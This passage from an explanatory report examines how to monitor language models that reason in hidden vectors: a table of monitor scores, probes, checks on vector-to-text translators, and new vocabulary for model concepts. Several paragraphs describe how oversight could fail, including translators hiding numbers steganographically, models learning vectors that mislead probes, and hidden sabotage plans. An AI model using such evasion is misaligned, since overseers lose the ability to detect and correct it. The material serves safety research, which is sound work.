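| Written reasoning: the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: hidden states, with a probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: the answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: vectors projected onto words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: hidden states, with a probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: vectors translated into text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
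| SIM-CoT: hidden states, with a probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar maths problems, monitors could detect reliance on hints about as well in the latent models as in written reasoning. Reading the text worked well because in 79 percent of the cases where the model relied on a hint, its answer differed from the last result it had calculated. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the suggested answer, so its reliance was harder to detect from the text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

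This supports the use of probes, but it is little evidence that long thoughts in vectors can be read. The probe in the table used the hidden states behind the answer. It scored 0.91 on familiar maths problems even with a version of the model that did no intermediate reasoning, so it could reach that score without reading any latent thoughts.

Getting labelled examples is a bigger problem. The researchers could check whether a hint had changed an answer by removing the hint and running the model again, but there is no test this easy for a hidden plan to sabotage a project. An ordinary language model that read the written maths solutions scored 0.88 without any labelled examples, and the same kind of monitor could look for sabotage with different instructions.

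A developer can run probes on its own models, but customers and outside investigators usually lack the access to do so. The developer can give them a transcript much more easily than the weights and the tools for reading vectors.

### How to check a translation

SIM-CoT's translator shows why translations need checking. On everyday questions, it turned every vector into a phrase beginning with "People". That failure is obvious, but a translator that wrote sensible, varied sentences could be just as wrong.

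One way to check a translation is to turn it back into a vector and compare that vector with the original. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2026 method called natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into another form and then rebuild the input from it. But a translator could pass this test by hiding numbers in its choice of words, as in the steganographic codes described earlier. Having another model reword the translation before the vector is rebuilt would remove much of that hidden information.

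Another check is to give the translator vectors from a different problem without indicating the swap. If it still describes the current problem, its description comes from the context rather than the vectors. An accurate translation should also help a reader predict what the model will do next better than they could from the question alone.

The most demanding check is to change the vector. If the translation gives 132 as the number the model is holding, researchers can edit the vector until the translation gives 122, then see whether the final total falls by ten. A fall of ten would show that the translated content affects the result, though the vector could still contain other things that the translator left out.

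Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, especially if the methods are similar. Li and colleagues found that the logit lens agreed with a closely related method at least 99.2 percent of the time, but agreed with Patchscopes, a less similar method, on about 75 percent of steps. Passing all these checks once may not be enough. If developers train a model against a translator or probe, the model may learn vectors that mislead that tool, just as a model can learn to hide misconduct in text.

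### New words for a model's concepts

Translation into existing English will lose something if the model uses concepts that people have no words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing new words. A new word could name a human concept that people want to teach a model, or a model's concept that people want to learn.

Researchers can add a word to a model's vocabulary by creating a new token and training only that token's vector. In demonstrations, one new word let users control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied. People already understood both concepts. Teaching people a concept that only the model has is harder, because training can't adjust a person in the same way.

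Suppose a model that reads X-rays relies on a pattern no radiologist has named. Its developer could call the pattern "velm" and show radiologists 50 images that have it and 50 that don't. If the radiologists could then sort new images as the model does, "velm" would be ordinary jargon, and the model could use it in reports that they could check. If they couldn't, reports that used the word would look readable, but radiologists still wouldn't know what it meant.

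Teaching people a model's concepts could work for a few important ones in a field where experts have time to learn them. It is less practical for a model that uses thousands of unfamiliar concepts, or whose concepts change each time the developer retrains it. People also learn slowly, so they would soon fall behind a model that kept inventing useful concepts.
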